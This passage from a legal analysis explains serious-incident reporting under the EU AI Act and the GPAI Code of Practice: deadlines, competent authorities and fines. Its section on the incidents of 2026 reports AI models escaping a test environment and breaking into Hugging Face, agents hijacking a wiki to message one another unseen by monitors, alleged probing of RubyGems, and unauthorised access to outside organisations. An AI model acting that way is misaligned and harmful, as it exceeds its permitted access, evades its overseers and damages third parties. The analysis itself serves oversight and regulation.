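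France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in a paper for the Council of the EU that an EU portal would add complexity. They proposed instead an ENISA website that would tell companies where and how to report, with only member states receiving the reports. DIGITALEUROPE supports the portal but shares some governments' worry that it would become a "honeypot" for attackers. CENTR, which represents Europe's national domain registries, preferred full reporting platforms in each country and complained that some governments were reducing these to information points.

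The Council has chosen national platforms for now. It agreed its position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position would give each member state a national entry point and add an information point at EU level. Negotiations will start once Parliament has agreed its own position.

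Article 73 is still missing from the Council's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The draft's title lists the laws it would amend, and the AI Act is not one of them. Parliament could add it. A member state could perhaps also accept AI reports through its own portal without a change in EU law, if the portal forwards them to the right authority.

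The Commission proposed a reform of the medical device rules on 16 December 2025. According to the UK government, it would extend the ordinary deadline for reporting device incidents from 15 to 30 days and keep the 2-day and 10-day limits. It would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so Article 73 would no longer apply to them, even for rights infringements. The maker of the chest-scan software would have to report the missed tumours, but would have to report the discrimination only if device law introduced such a duty. Legislators required matching rules for machinery, and the case for them is at least as strong for software that diagnoses cancer.

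TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns against taking devices out of the AI Act in this way. TÜV-Verband's members, Germany's technical inspection bodies, earn money from testing such products, so they have an interest in the outcome. The reform was still open to change in September 2026. The UK government expects it to be adopted in the second quarter of 2027, and Article 73(10) stands until then.

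### What happens after a report

Under the draft guidance, a provider that does not know exactly where an incident occurred should report to the authority for the deployer's business address. Within seven days, the authority must take measures under the EU's general market surveillance law, which can include withdrawing or recalling a dangerous product. The first report may be incomplete, and in the substation case the authority could have to decide on measures nine days after the fire, before anyone knows the cause. Under the draft, providers should answer the authority's questions within 24 hours.

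If the report concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. For example, an equality body investigating a recruitment tool could get the tool's test results this way.

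A provider whose system fails in Portugal has no duty under Article 73 to tell the authority in Finland, where the same system may be running. The Commission's response once an authority has notified it of an incident therefore matters a good deal, but the draft guidance contains only a fragment on this, which mentions an "Alert System".

All of this depends on national authorities being in place and staffed. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. It is unclear how many had done so by late 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experience of market surveillance on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings together their representatives, so some authorities are evidently at work.

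### When the AI Office takes over

For some systems the AI Office, the Commission department that also supervises general-purpose models, replaces the national authority. The amended Article 75 gives it exclusive competence over two groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or corporate group, that developed the model
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act

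The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

Two similar recruitment tools can therefore have different supervisors. If a model developer sells its own tool, it reports serious incidents to the AI Office. A start-up that builds a competing tool on the same model reports to the national authority in each country where the incident occurred. The deadlines are the same. The AI Office forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm happened. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland sells a tool that discriminates against applicants in Poland, Article 75(1a) requires the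 AI Office to inform the Irish authority, but not the Polish one. The Polish employer's own duty to inform the authorities partly closes this gap.

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and require a company to keep data. The Commission was still consulting on the detailed procedure in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for better protection of third parties who supply information.

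### Fines for failing to report

Article 99(4) sets the Act's standard fine at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies. The fine applies to breaches of a list of provisions that does not include Articles 72 and 73, and no entry expressly covers a provider that fails to report a serious incident to the authority. The list does include Article 26, so an employer that fails to tell the provider about a serious incident risks the full fine.

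The Omnibus closed this gap for companies under the AI Office. Article 75c allows the Office to fine a breach of "any applicable provision", including those not on the list. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company ignores certain orders.

National authorities have to act indirectly, through Article 16, which is on the list of provisions that carry the standard fine. Article 16 requires providers to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17, and that system must include post-market monitoring under Article 72 and procedures for reporting incidents under Article 73. A provider that never set up any monitoring therefore breaches Article 16 and risks the standard fine. A provider that has good procedures but conceals one incident is harder to fine, because the authority would have to argue that a procedure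 is not really in place if the company ignores it when it matters.

Article 20 probably works better for a single concealed incident. It obliges providers to inform the authorities once they know their system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 16 requires providers to comply with Article 20. Most serious incidents reveal such a risk, though one that only damages property might not.

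National penalty rules can fill the remaining gaps. The amended Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, which includes infringements of Articles 72 and 73. Member states may choose fines, warnings or other measures, as long as these are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The same missed report could therefore lead to a large fine in one country and a warning in another.

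For now, national penalties are the only option outside the AI Office's remit, because Articles 16, 17 and 20 have been postponed. But incident reporting has probably been compulsory in real-world tests since August 2026. If a company conceals an injury during such a test, and the member state has set penalties only for the provisions listed in Article 99(4), the authority may be unable to fine the company.

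## Serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models

Providers will file few reports under Article 73 before December 2027, but the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models already have a similar duty. A general-purpose model handles a wide range of tasks, and companies build it into many products. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models at the frontier of capability whose failures could do harm across the EU market. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

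Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). This duty differs from the one in Article 73.

| | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
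| To whom | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Since when | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Probably 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Similar, but only indirectly, plus any national penalties |

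Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

A model provider that hides one incident is easier to fine than the provider of a high-risk system. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a model provider for any intentional or negligent breach of "the relevant provisions", so the Commission does not have to argue that the company's procedures were defective. It can also fine a provider that gives misleading answers to a formal request or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

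### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI and other developers have signed, sets deadlines in Commitment 9. For the four harms in Article 3(49), signatories must send a first report within the Article 73 deadlines: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. The Code adds a 5-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

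The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis.

Signing the Code has limited legal effect. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it, while other providers must show compliance in another adequate way. But the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that had all the facts about a death on the first day but reported it on the ninth could therefore still be late under the Act. The Commission cannot fine a company just for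 breaking the Code, but it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). As with the form for high-risk systems, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the European law firm group act legal, notes that the template lacks an expected field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The AI Office will surely need that field, since updates are due every four weeks.

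### How a model can have a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction "of an AI system", but Article 55 applies to models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a chat window or tools for running code. On a very strict reading, a model could never have a serious incident, and Article 55(1)(c) would be pointless.

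The Code and the Commission's template avoid this result because their test is whether the model's "involvement" directly or indirectly led to the harm. The gap is small in practice, since a model can hardly harm anyone until it is part of a system. An AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) easily meets the Act's definition of a system, even if only the company that built it uses it.

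The glossary of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches among its four harms. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting these breaches therefore covers some events that the Act may not require anyone to report.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on 21 July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office.

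In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Accounts differ on whether the company filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, relying on Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but refused to give its date. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), published on 18 September, states that the company did not file one.

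Euractiv's main story was a third case, in which independent researchers allege that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report.

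*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fourth case, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's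 use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

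Uuk relays a report that the Commission sent the two companies more questions in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

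### Whether the duty covers unreleased models

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters for the think tank cep, argues that the incident "likely falls outside" the reporting rules. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, deal mainly with US state laws, which they think arguably did not require a report. On the EU, they say only that they expect the AI Office to receive information that would be useful in the United States, and that Article 78(5) allows it to share confidential information with other countries by agreement.

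Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act research, testing and development of a model before its release. He adds that Article 55 binds only providers that have placed a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also supports his position, since it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased research model therefore does not legally count as a general-purpose AI model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the two provisions in the same way.

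The exemption in Article 2(8) arguably does not cover breaking into another company's servers, because that is not "testing", whatever the developer was trying to do at the time. Article 2(8) also denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", and the break-in involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape. Even if either argument defeated the Article 2(8) exemption, it would not affect the definition in Article 3(63).

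Recital 115 is the best evidence for a wider duty. It calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya). Article 55(1)(b), which is binding, likewise requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Signatories to the Code also promise in Commitment 9 to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". If the duty covers development, it seems odd to exclude incidents from the stage at which developers run their most dangerous tests.

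However, companies continue to develop models that are already on the market by testing, retraining and modifying them, and an incident during that work fits the recital without conflicting with Article 2(8). For a model that has never been released, Küsters has the better reading, because neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override an express exclusion in the Act.

His argument is weaker for the incident he applies it to, because he attributes that incident to an unreleased model and leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol. Arnold and Llerena distinguish Sol from the unreleased model, which implies that Sol was already available. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market before the break-in, neither exclusion applies. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so Sol still counts even though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. Indirect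 involvement is enough, so Sol also counts if the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, as OpenAI maintains. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report, which is consistent with Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion.

Developers also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing code, which may bring some of these models under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. If a developer's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased model every day to maintain its software, the developer would probably have to report a serious incident it caused. If only engineers in San Francisco used the model, the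 developer could object that Article 2(1)(a), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only models and systems supplied or put into service "in the Union".

The Commission's question about whether models can break out of their environments plainly concerns testing as much as finished products, which suggests that the Commission does not consider tests exempt from its scrutiny. It can ask the question even if Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and Article 55 requires them to assess the risks of those models and secure them properly. Asking how a company contains its models is a reasonable way to check that it meets these duties, but an answer does not show that the company had to report a particular incident.

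Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights. Arnold and Llerena similarly want reporting laws to cover models that are not public, since developers run their strongest models internally, often with fewer safeguards. They are right that such reporting is needed, but guidance alone could not create a binding duty for models that the Act excludes. The Commission could invite voluntary reports, but that would be roughly the same as the current arrangement.

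### Whether the harm was serious enough

Even if a released model was involved, the Hugging Face case would be a serious incident only if it also led to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody died, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited. The most plausible candidate is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, for example if the models gained access to users' personal data. The models were looking for answers to a test, but that would not excuse exposing private files.

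The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats interference with rights as a serious incident only if it is large-scale. The guidance is written for high-risk systems, but Article 55 relies on the same definition of a serious incident, and the Commission could hardly interpret it differently for general-purpose models. Under this threshold, exposing the data of thousands of users might qualify, but exposing one engineer's password probably would not.

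The Hugging Face case is much simpler under the Code. A cyberattack by a company's own model is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading, and OpenAI had promised to report such breaches within five days when it signed the Code. Whether the Act also required this depends on the harm.

The wiki case is less clearly a serious incident. Nothing was stolen, and The Next Web reports no measurable harm. Thousands of machine-written posts on an abandoned website are a nuisance to its owner, but not serious harm to property. Under the Code, this would at most be a "near miss". Signatories must include patterns of near misses in reports on related serious incidents, but they need not report each near miss separately. So if OpenAI filed a report on the wiki, it probably did more than the Act required.

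The same reasoning applies to RubyGems. If OpenAI's account is accurate, there was no incident to report, and if the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack that is not known to have harmed anyone. The absence of a formal report therefore does not prove a breach, although Euractiv's headline suggests one. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which seems correct, and the narrow reading is the better interpretation of the present text.

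Anthropic's case is closer to the Hugging Face case, because its model got into other organisations' systems. Whether Article 55 applied depends on whether the model was on the market and what it reached in those systems.

Arnold and Llerena think reporting laws should cover loss of control and model theft even when they cause no harm. This is a good argument for changing the law. If an AI agent spends two months on somebody else's website without its developer noticing, regulators have reason to want to know, because the next agent may do something worse.

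### When delay becomes undue

For signatories, the Code's deadlines are the obvious measure of "undue" delay. If OpenAI first learned of its models' role when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, the five-day deadline fell on 21 July, the day OpenAI made its own public disclosure. If its staff had made the connection earlier, the deadline fell earlier too. A provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline, but it would struggle to justify taking a month to report when signatories must do so within five days.

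Because the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the models' coordination before the Hugging Face break-in, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. Outsiders discovered the activity on the wiki and on RubyGems. Article 55(1)(c) partly corrects for this by requiring providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, not just report the ones they hear about. The Code spells this out by requiring signatories to check media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report problems. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on these models.

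According to The Next Web, Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the company said anything in public. The Code's deadlines apply only to serious incidents. If this was one, and OpenAI did not tell the AI Office before it went public, the delay would exceed every deadline.

The Commission would face a further difficulty in fining anyone for delay in the Hugging Face case. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the power to fine under Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026. A court would probably not accept a fine for a delay that ended before then. It would be different if a company still had not reported a serious incident from May in September, because the breach would have continued after the power to fine took effect.

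### When one event falls under both articles

Once the high-risk rules apply, a single fault in a general-purpose model can trigger both duties. Suppose that in 2028 a start-up sells a new CV-screening tool built on another company's model with systemic risk. The model's developer updates it, and the tool begins rejecting applicants in four member states because of their ethnicity.

The start-up is the provider of a high-risk system, so it reports to the national authorities under Article 73. This is very probably a widespread infringement, so the start-up has two days to report. The model's developer reports to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c), once it knows or reasonably suspects that its update was involved. Commitment 9 has no special deadline for widespread infringements, so the developer has 15 days under the Code, 13 more than the start-up, which has to work out what went wrong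 even though the developer caused the fault.

Neither report can replace the other. The start-up knows which applicants its tool rejected, but it probably cannot tell what changed inside the model. The developer can find that out and knows which other customers received the same update, perhaps including a bank that scores loan applications. The Act does not require the start-up to notify the developer, but it would be sensible to do so on the first day.

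If the developer itself sells the tool, it must file both reports, normally with the AI Office. One document might serve for both if it arrives within two days and answers the questions on both forms.
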